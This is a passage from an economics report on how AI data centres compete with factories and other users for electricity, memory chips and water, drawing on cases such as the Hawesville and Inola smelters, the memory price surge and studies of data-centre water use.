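Other electricity users near Hawesville may gain from the new tenant, TeraWulf. The local power cooperative, Big Rivers, lost about $40 million in transmission revenue after the smelter closed. TeraWulf will pay more than $10 million a year for the lines and over $16 million in surcharges, and some of that money will help lower other customers' bills. TeraWulf needed approval, so it had an interest in presenting the deal favourably, but these payments are part of its contract.

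The exchange is much worse for industrial employment. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 permanent staff at the site, and Anthropic will add some. The smelter was also a significant supplier of the high-purity aluminium used in aircraft and weapons, so this is one of the few cases in which losing a single plant could cause trouble for larger factories.

A similar sale is under way at Massena in upstate New York, where Alcoa closed its East smelter in 2014 because it could not compete with cheaper foreign producers. Bitcoin miners moved into part of the building in 2018. In October 2026 Alcoa agreed to sell some of the land to a data centre company for up to $315 million, 凤凰网 reports. The planned campus would use up to 635 megawatts, but New York's one-year ban on large data centres has put it on hold, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). After the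 Hawesville sale, the largest idle American smelter that could still reopen is New Madrid in Missouri, which closed in 2024. As of February, its owner had given no sign of its plans.

### The new smelter in Oklahoma

Century and Emirates Global Aluminium plan to build a $4 billion smelter at Inola, Oklahoma. It could make 750,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, more than all American smelters produced in 2024, and would employ about 1,000 people permanently, according to The Frontier's *There’s been a lot of big claims about the Inola smelter* (2026). At 14 MWh a tonne, it would use 10.5 TWh of electricity a year, nearly 5 per cent of the IEA's estimate for all US data centres in 2025.

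Century announced plans for a new smelter in March 2024, preferred a site in northeastern Kentucky and won a federal grant of up to $500 million, but for a long time it could not find the power. More than a year after the announcement, one of its executives said that electricity was not available at the fixed long-term price a smelter needs. In January 2026 Century joined the Emirati company's project in Oklahoma instead, so the smelter may still be built in the United States, though not in Kentucky. Oklahoma had the fourth-lowest average electricity price of any state in 2024, and its governor had offered more than $275 million in incentives, including discounts on power.

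Johansen reports that in early November 2026 the partners had largely agreed on the main financing terms and were moving towards final documents for a power contract. They had not yet made a final decision to invest.

Government help may matter more to that decision than a few dollars on the power price. Century expects to be allowed to import aluminium, up to its share of the smelter's output, at a 25 per cent tariff instead of 50 per cent. Its 40 per cent stake equals 300,000 tonnes a year, so at $3,150 a tonne the concession would save it about $236 million a year. If electricity cost $55 a megawatt-hour instead of $40, Century's share of the extra cost would be $63 million a year.

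Local opposition is now the most immediate threat to the smelter. Inola's council has suspended permits until 7 April 2027, when residents will vote on the project (Scheyder, 2026, *Explainer-What’s next for Trump’s aluminum smelter project in Oklahoma?*). Oklahoma's attorney general is also suing to stop it on environmental grounds. To address pollution concerns, the companies have promised to cut planned fluoride emissions by 37 per cent. Home expected the first metal in 2030 if construction began by the end of 2026, but a start that early now looks very unlikely.

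If the smelter opens, American aluminium production will more than double during the AI boom. That would be strong evidence that a state with plenty of cheap power can host heavy industry despite competition from data centres, but weaker evidence that the market alone would support it, since the project relies on tariffs, discounts and possibly a federal grant.

### Competition for connections in other countries

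In March 2023 the Norwegian ammunition maker Nammo wanted to expand its factory north of Oslo to meet demand from the war in Ukraine, but complained that a data centre serving TikTok had taken the spare electricity. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) cites a *Financial Times* interview in which Nammo's chief executive said that "our future growth is challenged by the storage of cat videos". The local utility replied that it served customers in the order they applied and could not supply more without new infrastructure. European governments urgently wanted ammunition and would probably have paid slightly more for it, so Nammo might have been able to expand if the utility had rationed electricity by raising the price instead of by queue.

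Ireland has restricted data centres instead. They used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. By then the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed connections again, on condition that new data centres provide generators or batteries able to match their demand. This protects existing users from shortages, but it does not help a new factory connect where the lines are already full.

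British Columbia, where a public utility supplies most of the power, uses quotas. In December 2022 the province suspended new connections for cryptocurrency miners. In October 2025 it announced that it would make the ban permanent and let AI projects compete for 300 megawatts every two years, with another 100 megawatts for other data centres. Mines and other traditional industries do not have to compete. The policy comes close to reserving electricity for industry, but it risks turning away a data centre that would have paid for new supply.

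In the Netherlands, more than 10,000 businesses were waiting for a new or larger grid connection in 2025. Data centres account for only part of that wait, because solar farms, heat pumps and electric vehicles also take up capacity on the Dutch grid. The length of a queue is therefore a poor measure of the harm data centres do.

### Who loses power in an emergency

Grid operators also ration electricity by the hour when demand threatens to exceed supply, as PJM nearly had to in the 2026 heatwave. A forced cut can do far more damage than a high price. If a smelter loses power for more than a few hours, for example, the metal starts to solidify in its electrolysis cells, and restarting them can take months.

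At Hawesville, the data centre's contract lets the utility cut its supply before that of any customer with uninterruptible service, for instance to deal with local voltage problems or when the regional grid operator declares its highest level of emergency. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that allows them to be disconnected remotely in an emergency. This would also apply to a new smelter.

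Some smelters earn money by voluntarily cutting production. In Australia, the government pays Alcoa to stop some production lines for about an hour when the grid is under stress. Rio Tinto's Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand is paid to cut production in dry seasons, when hydroelectric reservoirs run low, as Gallucci reports.

This flexibility could be valuable in PJM. A smelter the size of Hawesville would draw about 400 megawatts. At the capacity price for 2028–29, it would owe about $48 million a year in capacity charges, or $190 per tonne of aluminium. If it could halve its demand during the few hours that set the charge, it would save $95 a tonne, equivalent to cutting its power price by almost $7 per megawatt-hour. This would narrow but not close the gap between $40 and $55.

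### Bitcoin miners in New York and China

Cryptocurrency mining allows a comparison between places where electricity prices can rise and places where governments fix them. Miners fill warehouses with computers that compete to solve puzzles for Bitcoin. Like AI data centres, these warehouses use a lot of electricity, employ few people and send what they produce elsewhere.

Benetton and colleagues first studied upstate New York, where higher demand raises the price of electricity. Miners use more electricity when Bitcoin is expensive, but households and shops have little reason to. The economists therefore used the Bitcoin price to isolate electricity price changes that miners caused, and measured how other customers responded. When the electricity price rose 10 per cent, households used only 0.7 per cent less and small businesses 1.7 per cent less, so nearly all of the increase ended up in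 their bills.

Cryptomining cost the average household $88 a year and the average small business $168. Households and small businesses together paid an extra $296 million, of which households paid $204 million. Local governments collected almost $40 million more in taxes, equal to about 14 per cent of those extra payments, and electricity producers gained at least $62 million.

In China, provincial governments set electricity prices and seldom changed them, so when cryptominers arrived, other users could face shortages instead of higher bills. Benetton and colleagues used yearly statistics for 218 inland cities and their surroundings, and found signs of mining in 52 of them. They compared these with similar cities that had no miners, before and after mining began. In the mining cities, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 per cent, wages by 10 per cent and GDP by 8.2 per cent.

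The Chinese losses are far larger than the extra bills in New York, but the study measured different things in two very different economies, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage came from rationing. City statistics also cannot show which firms ran short of power. Industrial decline may have attracted the miners, because they look for spare electricity and failing industry can leave some unused, as when miners moved into Alcoa's closed smelter at Massena. Before mining began, the cities with miners had followed similar trends to the others, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

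Benetton and colleagues consider the Chinese estimates plausible because the estimates apply only to the places miners chose, which were mostly small, and would not expect the same result in a city like Beijing. An effect of 8.2 per cent of GDP is still hard to accept as a guide to how a data centre would affect an American county.

The New York results are more relevant to American factories that already have a connection, since their electricity prices can rise too. The results may understate the pressure from AI, because AI companies can keep buying electricity at prices that would make Bitcoin mining unprofitable, and they build on a larger scale. Unlike Bitcoin mining, though, AI might also help nearby factories become more productive.

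The Chinese results are a better warning for companies still waiting for a grid connection, because these companies cannot get electricity by offering to pay more either. But a repeat of the study for AI could miss the harm if it used the same statistics. TeraWulf and Anthropic expect to invest about $14 billion at Hawesville, in a county with fewer than 10,000 people, so local investment will rise sharply even if no other company can get the power to build a factory.

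## Chips and memory: who loses supply and who gains orders

Factories whose products contain chips compete with data centres for supply, even if they have a secure grid connection and cheap power. The worst shortage is in memory, whose price has risen by several hundred per cent in a year. Electronics makers everywhere pay this higher price to memory manufacturers, so the data-centre boom expands one branch of manufacturing while shrinking another.

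### How AI memory displaces ordinary memory

Phones, computers and cars hold the data they are working on in memory called DRAM and store files in slower memory called NAND. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside an AI processor is a stack of DRAM chips that delivers data much faster than ordinary DRAM. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's advanced memory, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). They make HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same clean rooms, on the same silicon discs, called wafers.

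HBM uses more silicon per bit than DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, partly because the vertical connections through the stack take up space and one faulty layer can spoil the whole stack. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a "3-to-1 trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation of HBM. According to S&P Global (2026), it was already more than three to one by June 2026.

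Suppose manufacturers process 100 wafers, each yielding one unit of ordinary memory. If they move ten wafers to HBM, they lose 10 units of ordinary memory and gain only 3.3 units of HBM. If a new generation of HBM needs four times as much silicon per unit as ordinary memory, the same 3.3 units take up 13.3 wafers, so ordinary supply falls again even if data centres buy no more memory than before. The table shows how far the price of ordinary memory would have to rise under two invented demand elasticities.

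| Silicon per bit of HBM, compared with ordinary memory | Wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary memory left | Price rise if demand elasticity is 0.5 | Price rise if demand elasticity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 | 90 | 23% | 69% |
| 4 times | 13.3 | 86.7 | 33% | 105% |

Manufacturers also have little reason to make ordinary memory unless a wafer of it sells for about as much as a wafer of HBM. If processing costs are similar, this means that

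price of ordinary memory per bit ≈ price of HBM per bit ÷ 3

If AI companies bid up the price of HBM by 20 per cent, phone makers eventually have to pay about 20 per cent more for their memory too. Long contracts and the time it takes to convert production lines slow this adjustment.

Data centres also buy huge amounts of ordinary memory and storage, so HBM is only part of the problem. The table compares Micron's revenue in the summer quarter of 2026 with a year earlier, using figures from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

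| Micron's customers | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Other data centres | $1.6 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Everyone else, including makers of phones, computers and cars | $5.2 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Total | $11.3 billion | $54.2 billion |

Data-centre storage drives brought in nearly $10 billion of the 2026 total, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, and made up over two-thirds of Micron's NAND revenue. HBM contains no NAND, so the three-to-one ratio cannot explain why storage has become scarce too.

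### Prices since 2025

Rojas reports that basic DRAM reached $27.50 a chip in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row. Prices began rising faster in the first half of 2026, when the shortage spread from HBM to nearly every kind of memory, according to Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026). The research firm IDC estimates in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that phone makers' memory costs rose about 350 per cent in a year.

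Sales figures for the whole industry also imply that the average DRAM price rose by about 350 per cent. World DRAM revenue rose by 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

Supply has therefore barely responded. A 4 per cent increase in shipments after a 350 per cent increase in price implies a supply elasticity of about 0.01, compared with about 0.8 for electricity in the Dallas Fed's results. Power companies could start up idle plants, but memory makers were already running their clean rooms close to full. Shipments have also grown far less than the roughly 20 per cent increase in industry DRAM shipments that Micron forecast for 2026 in December 2025.

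Customers outside Micron's two data-centre units paid the company $14.7 billion more in the summer quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Micron has about a fifth of world DRAM revenue, so if its rivals sell a similar mix, such customers are paying memory makers roughly $70 billion more a quarter in total. Dallas Fed economists initially estimated that data centres had added $34.4 billion to American generators' revenue over almost five years. Although memory buyers are spread across the world, in money terms the AI boom costs other industries and their customers far more through memory than through electricity.

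The steepest increases in memory prices may be over. Phone makers' memory costs grew by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 50 to 100 per cent in earlier quarters, according to IDC. But buyers may still struggle to get the memory they want. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), unnamed industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30 to 50 per cent for the next two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast that the industry's shipments will grow by more than 20 per cent in 2027. The sources may be referring only to the memory available to customers without long-term contracts.

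### Phones, computers and cars

The same increase in memory prices affects products very differently. The table applies a 350 per cent rise to assumed round figures for the memory in each product.

| Product | Selling price | Cost of memory before | Added cost | Added cost as a share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | $150 | $15 | $53 | 35% |
| Premium phone | $1,000 | $50 | $175 | 18% |
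| Laptop | $700 | $60 | $210 | 30% |
| Ordinary car | $30,000 | $40 | $140 | 0.5% |
| Car with advanced driver assistance | $40,000 | $200 | $700 | 1.8% |

Phone shipments have followed this pattern. Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, about 72 million (22 per cent) fewer than a year earlier and the largest drop IDC has recorded. Two other research firms, Counterpoint (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*) and Omdia (Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*), put the drop at 20 per cent. Omdia found that Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell by 5 per cent, while shipments fell by 29 per cent at Xiaomi and 39 per cent at OPPO, which both sell many cheap phones.

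Memory is not the only cause of the drop in phone sales, because other components have also become more expensive. But Micron reported in December 2025 that phone sales were still growing slowly, and the sharp reversal came as memory prices soared. The size of the drop is also plausible, since at a demand elasticity of 0.2, a price rise of 350 per cent would cut the amount of memory buyers use by about a quarter. IDC expects no recovery before 2028, with many people keeping their old phones for longer.

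Computer makers are also getting less memory. In late 2025 Micron's division for phones and computers shipped less than in the previous quarter, though higher prices raised its revenue by 13 per cent. It was later the company's only division to ship less, and it earned an 88 per cent margin on consumer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Computer makers are probably getting less because all memory customers are short of supply and data centres pay at least as much. The high margin weakens the alternative explanation, that memory makers neglect computers because they earn too little from them.

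Carmakers can easily afford the higher price, but one missing chip can stop them from finishing a car. This happened in 2021 and 2022, the period that *When the Chips Went Down* (Tito, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on motor vehicle production, examines. *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* (Huang, 2026) reports that carmakers in the current shortage are absorbing higher costs and trying to secure supplies. *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026) lists cars with advanced electronics among the worst-affected products, especially in China.

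Evidence that AI has stopped car production is weaker. Stellantis announced on 2 November 2026 that a shortage of components for engine control units had significantly disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy, and that the problem could last into December (Yang, 2026, *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy*). Engine control units depend mainly on processors and power chips from older production lines, so a memory shortage is not the obvious explanation. Moreover, Micron's division for cars and industrial equipment shipped more memory in late 2025 than in the previous quarter.

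AI could still be affecting these simpler chips indirectly. At a trade fair in Munich in November, the interim chief executive of Nexperia, which makes basic chips for cars, described its supply as "totally oversubscribed", according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Strains Capacity for Some Automotive Chips, Executives Warn*. STMicroelectronics' chief executive spoke of bottlenecks at the companies that make and package chips. Separately, a dispute over control of Nexperia disrupted its deliveries in late 2025.

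### When new memory plants will open

Memory makers can add some supply by fitting more bits on each wafer, but Micron's chief executive says they also need new clean rooms. Clean rooms are slow to build, and Micron reported in December 2025 that construction times were getting longer. The table shows Micron's latest schedule, as reported by Evertiq.

| Micron plant | First output |
|---|---|
| Idaho, first plant | Mid-2027 |
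| Idaho, second plant | Late 2028 |
| Expansion in Japan | Second half of 2028 |
| New storage-chip plant in Singapore | Second half of 2028 |
| New York, first plant | 2030 |

After a plant produces its first wafers, filling it with machines and raising output takes more time. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by just over 20 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise total supply by almost 50 per cent over the two years. How much of this reaches phones and cars depends on data centres. Assuming data centres take half of all DRAM now, their use would have to grow by less than about 41 per cent a year for other buyers to get more. In December 2025 Micron expected worldwide HBM sales to grow by about 40 per cent a year until 2028. That forecast was in dollars and covered only HBM, but it suggests that other buyers may get little extra supply. Micron's chief executive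 now says he has no "line of sight" to a time when supply will match demand.

Data centre companies have also reserved much of the future memory supply. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year contracts and that memory makers have committed up to 70 per cent of their capacity under long-term deals. Micron has 26 agreements under which customers must pay even if they don't take the memory. It expects these to bring in more than 35 per cent of its revenue through 2030, and customers have pledged $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits.

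Long contracts leave buyers without them more exposed to shortages. If 70 per cent of supply is under contract and total production falls 5 per cent short, a manufacturer that honours every contract has to cut deliveries to everyone else by about 17 per cent. A small electronics maker without the cash for a large deposit is in much the same position as a factory waiting for a grid connection. But the contracts make it safer for memory companies to build new plants, because customers share the risk of a slump.

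Such a slump could end the shortage sooner than the construction schedule suggests. Some phone makers raised their production plans because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027, and IDC warns that they could end up with unsold stock if demand stays weak. If AI companies also cut back, there could already be too much memory on the market when new plants open in 2028. Device makers would then benefit from capacity that the AI boom had paid for, just as factories would benefit from surplus power stations.

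### Advanced processors

The most advanced processors are scarce for similar reasons. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The paper describes an industry with few producers and high profits, where a new plant costs tens of billions of dollars and needs expertise that competitors find hard to copy. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to volume production.

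AI processors compete directly with the processors in high-end phones and laptops because they are made on the same kinds of production lines. Most car and factory equipment, such as engine controllers, uses older chips that don't need TSMC's newest lines, so AI is more likely to affect these products through memory or the packaging of finished chips. AI chipmakers also compete for machinery and engineers, both for current production and for expansion.

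### Why the location of the data centre matters less

A data centre in Virginia raises electricity prices for factories on the same grid. But it raises memory prices equally for phone factories in Vietnam and Texas, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

The harm is uneven. According to IDC, large companies with secure supplies and expensive products are gaining market share. Samsung also has the advantage of making its own memory. A country whose factories mainly assemble cheap phones loses more work than one that makes premium phones or cars, and keeping data centres out of the country would not prevent that loss.

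The United States has exempted many AI products from its recent tariffs. By the end of 2025, AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 4.5 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for other goods, according to research by Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh, described in Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost*. At those rates, a data centre importing $100 million of equipment would pay $4.5 million in tariffs, while a factory importing the same value of ordinary machinery would pay $12.1 million. For some American manufacturers, that difference could be larger than the amount data centres add to their electricity bills.

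Data centres also compete with other buyers for simpler equipment. Axios points out that data centres need the same cooling systems as apartment and office buildings. Its article is mostly about trade, though, and gives no estimate of how much more other buyers pay.

### Who gets the orders

When electronics makers pay more for memory, much of the money goes to other manufacturers, the memory makers. Micron's net income was $37.7 billion in the summer quarter of 2026 alone. In the earlier example of a region with a fixed power supply, factories lost money to the owners of power stations instead.

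Waugh found that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023. Imports of these products grew by more than 70 per cent over the two years, while other imports grew by 3 per cent. About half of the AI-related imports were processors, memory and other computing hardware, and most of the rest was electrical, networking and cooling equipment.

Taiwan is the largest supplier of computing hardware to the United States, but Mexico supplies about a quarter of all AI-related imports, more than any other country, because it also makes much of the other equipment. These goods therefore make up almost 6 per cent of all US imports. US imports from Mexico rose by more than 6 per cent in 2025, while those from Canada fell, even though both countries faced the same tariff treatment. Waugh attributes the difference largely to AI.

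Import figures exaggerate what the final exporter earns. If a Mexican plant assembles a $100,000 server from $80,000 of Taiwanese and Korean parts, US statistics count the whole $100,000 as an import from Mexico. Input-output analysis avoids this by tracing each country's contribution at every stage of production. Oxford Economics' *Who exactly benefits from the US AI data centre boom?* (2026) uses this method and finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam and Mexico gain the most from American data centre investment, with Taiwan at the centre of the supply chains. But an input-output table records only the orders that data centres bring, so it cannot show whether other industries in those countries have lost workers or sales as a result.

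The United States gets less of the manufacturing work than its spending would suggest. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 per cent. Carpinelli and colleagues find that this added much less to GDP than the growth rate implies, because so much of the hardware was imported. American companies mainly provide chip design, cloud services and AI models. Makers of turbines and grid equipment also gain, and Micron's plants in Idaho and New York would increase American chip production, though the first wafers from New York are four years away.

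Waugh estimates that the US goods trade deficit would have been about $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. Corden and Neary's model predicts a larger deficit in manufactured goods, but this one is poor evidence that American factories have shrunk, because many of the imports are chips and servers that no American plant could have supplied in those quantities. Waugh also did not separate higher prices from larger volumes, so part of the increase may come from higher memory chip prices.

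### Have older industries shrunk in South Korea and Taiwan?

South Korea and Taiwan resemble the oil exporters in the Dutch disease literature more closely than the United States does, because they sell a scarce product whose price has soared. In *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues find that export prices have risen faster than import costs in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. This is a terms-of-trade gain. If a country's chip prices double while its import prices rise by 10 per cent, the same chip exports buy 82 per cent more imports. National income can then grow much faster than real GDP, which measures only how much the country produces. Countries that import large amounts of AI hardware have had terms-of-trade losses.

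Under the model, such a boom would squeeze the exporter's other tradable industries. In South Korea, the five largest exporters earned 43 per cent of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. This looks like such a squeeze, but their share could have risen without any decline in other industries.

The five firms' share of South Korea's exports rose from 27 per cent in early 2024 to 43 per cent two years later, while everyone else's fell from 73 to 57 per cent. Other exporters' revenue fell only if total exports grew by less than 28 per cent over that period. For example, if exports were worth 100 at the start and other exporters earned 73 in both years, the total would have risen to 128 and the five firms' revenue from 27 to 55. The bulletin does not name the five firms, and some of them may not make chips.

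Export shares do not show whether chips are causing deindustrialisation. Other exports could fall for different reasons. Korean steel and petrochemical companies, for example, also face strong Chinese competition and American tariffs. Growth in older industries would not rule out deindustrialisation. A better test would be to track the output of industries such as machinery and chemicals, and check whether the firms that did worst were those that shared engineers, electricity or suppliers with chipmakers.

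Any squeeze would probably work differently in the two countries. South Korea's boom depends heavily on memory, and the world's memory makers have earned several times more while shipping only about 4 per cent more DRAM, which required few extra production workers. The resource movement effect should therefore be small until construction of new plants speeds up, and most of the pressure on other Korean exporters would come from the spending effect or a stronger currency. Corden and Neary thought the same of North Sea oil in Britain. Taiwan makes more of the processors and servers, and AI companies need more of these to expand, so its chip industry is more likely to draw engineers and electricity away from other factories.

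The spending effect will be weaker if the chipmakers save their profits or invest them in plants abroad. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that large export windfalls could also feed domestic asset price bubbles in some places.

Unlike oil, though, chips are manufactured goods, so South Korea's manufacturing sector can grow even while its older branches shrink, and its workers gain valuable experience. The greater danger may be dependence on a few companies. Memory prices have often collapsed after shortages, and if South Korea had lost its other exporters by then, it would have less export income to offset the fall.

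## Water

Memory chips sell on a world market, but water rarely leaves its river basin or aquifer, so a data centre competes for it only with nearby users. Nationally, data centres use far less water than farms or factories, but conflicts arise in particular towns and dry regions, often over the capacity of pipes and treatment plants on the hottest days.

### How much water data centres use

Water that a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer counts as withdrawn. The part that does not return, usually because it evaporates, counts as consumed. A power station that runs river water through its condensers and puts it back withdraws a large amount but consumes little.

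Data centres consume most of the water they withdraw. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collected figures for 65 large facilities. The typical one withdrew 121,000 gallons a day (a US gallon is 3.8 litres) and consumed 74 per cent of it. Customers of American public water systems consume about 12 per cent on average and return the rest, mostly through the sewers, for others to use again. The heaviest user among the data centres withdrew 3.9 million gallons a day, 32 times as much as the typical one.

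The table compares data centres with other American water users, in billions of gallons a year. The figures for farms, public systems and power stations come from the US Geological Survey's *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20*. USGS also estimates how much water manufacturers take from their own wells and intakes, but not how much they consume, and it has no national estimate for data centres. The 2023 figure for data centres comes from Berkeley Lab, and the forecast comes from *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

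| Billions of gallons a year | Withdrawn | Consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crop irrigation, 2010–20 average | 38,500 | 27,600 |
| Power stations (fresh water), 2010–20 average | 30,200 | 1,060 |
| Public water systems, 2010–20 average | 12,900 | 1,540 |
| Manufacturers' own supplies, 2020 | 4,800 | no estimate |
| Data centres on site, 2023 | about 23 | 17.4 |
| Data centres on site, 2030 forecast | 80–150 | 60–110 |
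| Data centres through electricity, 2023 or 2025 | no reliable estimate | 54–211 |

Farms consume about 1,600 times as much water as data centres consumed on site in 2023. Manufacturers withdraw about 200 times as much as data centres, even without counting the water they buy from public systems.

The 2030 forecast assumes that each unit of computing needs as much water as in 2024. Steady improvements could halve it, according to Han and colleagues. Published assumptions differ even more widely. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) calculated on-site consumption in 2030 of about 17 billion gallons using the lowest assumptions and about 400 billion using the highest. Even the higher figure is less than 2 per cent of what irrigation consumes.

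The water consumed in generating data centres' electricity is harder to estimate. Berkeley Lab's figure of 211 billion gallons for 2023 implies 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) cites a rate of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for plants that burn fuel or use nuclear power, which would reduce the 2023 total to 83 billion gallons. The consultancy Bluefield Research estimates 54 billion gallons for 2025.

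Much of the disagreement is about hydropower, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. If they attribute all of it, American hydropower consumes 22 gallons per kilowatt-hour, as Masanet shows. The figure falls to 1.1 gallons if they count only the evaporation that the dam added and divide it equally among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control. A reservoir loses about as much water whether or not a data centre buys the power, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how much water data centres take from other users.

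Some much larger figures probably count water withdrawn rather than water consumed. According to Latitude Media, the investor group Ceres estimates that generating electricity for data centres in seven states used about 3.4 trillion gallons of water, three times what all American steam-driven power stations consume.

### Why scarcity rarely shows up in the price

Public systems supply about 97 per cent of the water that American data centres use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). They generally set rates to cover the cost of treating and delivering water, and in some states a commission must approve those rates. Unlike wholesale electricity prices, the rates do not jump when supply runs short.

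If water went to the highest bidder, data centres could easily outbid other users. At an assumed $5 per thousand gallons, the typical facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample would pay about $220,000 a year for water. A tenfold price increase could ruin a farm but would still be a small expense for a data centre, which can cost billions of dollars to build.

Authorities decide who gets water. In most western states, the oldest claim to a river comes first, so the newest users lose their supply first in a drought. This gives a farm or factory with an old water right a protection against newcomers that it lacks in the electricity market. A factory that buys from the same city system as a data centre doesn't have this protection, because both depend on the city's rights. Eastern states generally let landowners beside a river make "reasonable" use of it.

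Water scarcity shows up as a refused connection, a drought limit or a long wait for new pipes. Public water systems must be able to meet demand on the hottest day, when evaporative cooling needs the most water. Han and colleagues find that a data centre's peak demand is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. At a ratio of six, the typical facility, which uses an average of 121,000 gallons a day, would need 730,000 gallons a day of capacity.

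Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they use water as they did in 2024. New York City's whole supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion. The biggest technology companies could afford it, since the upper figure is about what they are spending on computing infrastructure each month this year. Time is the greater constraint, because finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

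*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), a study of American counties, finds that data centres add to the load on public water systems. Factories' water rates can rise if a utility spreads the cost of new pipes over all its customers. Some developers pay for the work themselves. In Wisconsin, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million.

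### Saving water by using more electricity

A data centre can avoid evaporating water by blowing outside air over its cooling equipment, but this usually takes more electricity. In *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, Alston, Love and Haider (2026) modelled a facility in Michigan whose computing equipment draws 200 megawatts. They calculated which power stations would supply it and how much water those stations would consume.

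| Cooling system | Electricity per year | Water consumed on site | Water consumed by power stations | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 TWh | 1.70 billion gallons | 1.18 billion | 2.89 billion |
| Outside air when the weather allows, water-cooled chiller otherwise | 2.76 TWh | 0.85 billion | 1.05 billion | 1.90 billion |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 TWh | 0.06 billion | 1.56 billion | 1.62 billion |

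Replacing the water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one cuts on-site water consumption by 97 per cent and total water consumption by 44 per cent, but raises electricity use by 32 per cent. The extra power averages 112 megawatts, about as much as eleven of the 10-megawatt factories in the earlier examples use when running continuously. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $30 for every thousand gallons saved on site, six times the water rate assumed above. An operator therefore has little financial reason to give up evaporative cooling unless water is unavailable.

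Alston and colleagues used the least efficient published values for both chillers, so the difference at a new data centre may be smaller. It is also unclear how much electricity evaporative cooling saves on the hottest days. Han and colleagues quote a claim that it reduces electricity demand at planned campuses in Louisiana by 25 to 35 per cent during summer peaks. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) applies the same range only to the power used for cooling. If the range applies to total demand, a campus that draws 1,000 megawatts with dry cooling would save 250 to 350 megawatts. If it applies only to cooling, and cooling accounts for 30 per cent of the load, the saving would be about 75 to 105 megawatts.

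Using less electricity for cooling in summer matters to factories because summer peaks determine how much generating capacity a region needs. A town that refuses water to a data centre protects its other water users. But if the operator builds there anyway with dry cooling, the extra demand for electricity can raise power costs for factories across the region, including many that never used the town's water.

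Competition for water can also move to other river basins. In Alston and colleagues' model, the power stations that respond to the new electricity demand consume water there. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights each gallon by how scarce water is where it is consumed. By this measure, dry cooling does more harm than good in some regions, because the extra electricity it needs comes from power stations in very dry places.

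The term "closed loop" often causes confusion because liquid can circulate in sealed pipes past the chips while a cooling tower outside evaporates water to remove the heat. Meta's campus in Indiana uses closed-loop liquid cooling but will still require 8 million gallons a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Filling the pipes takes little water. Masanet estimates that the main chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre holds at most 400,000 gallons, about as much as the typical facility withdraws in three days.

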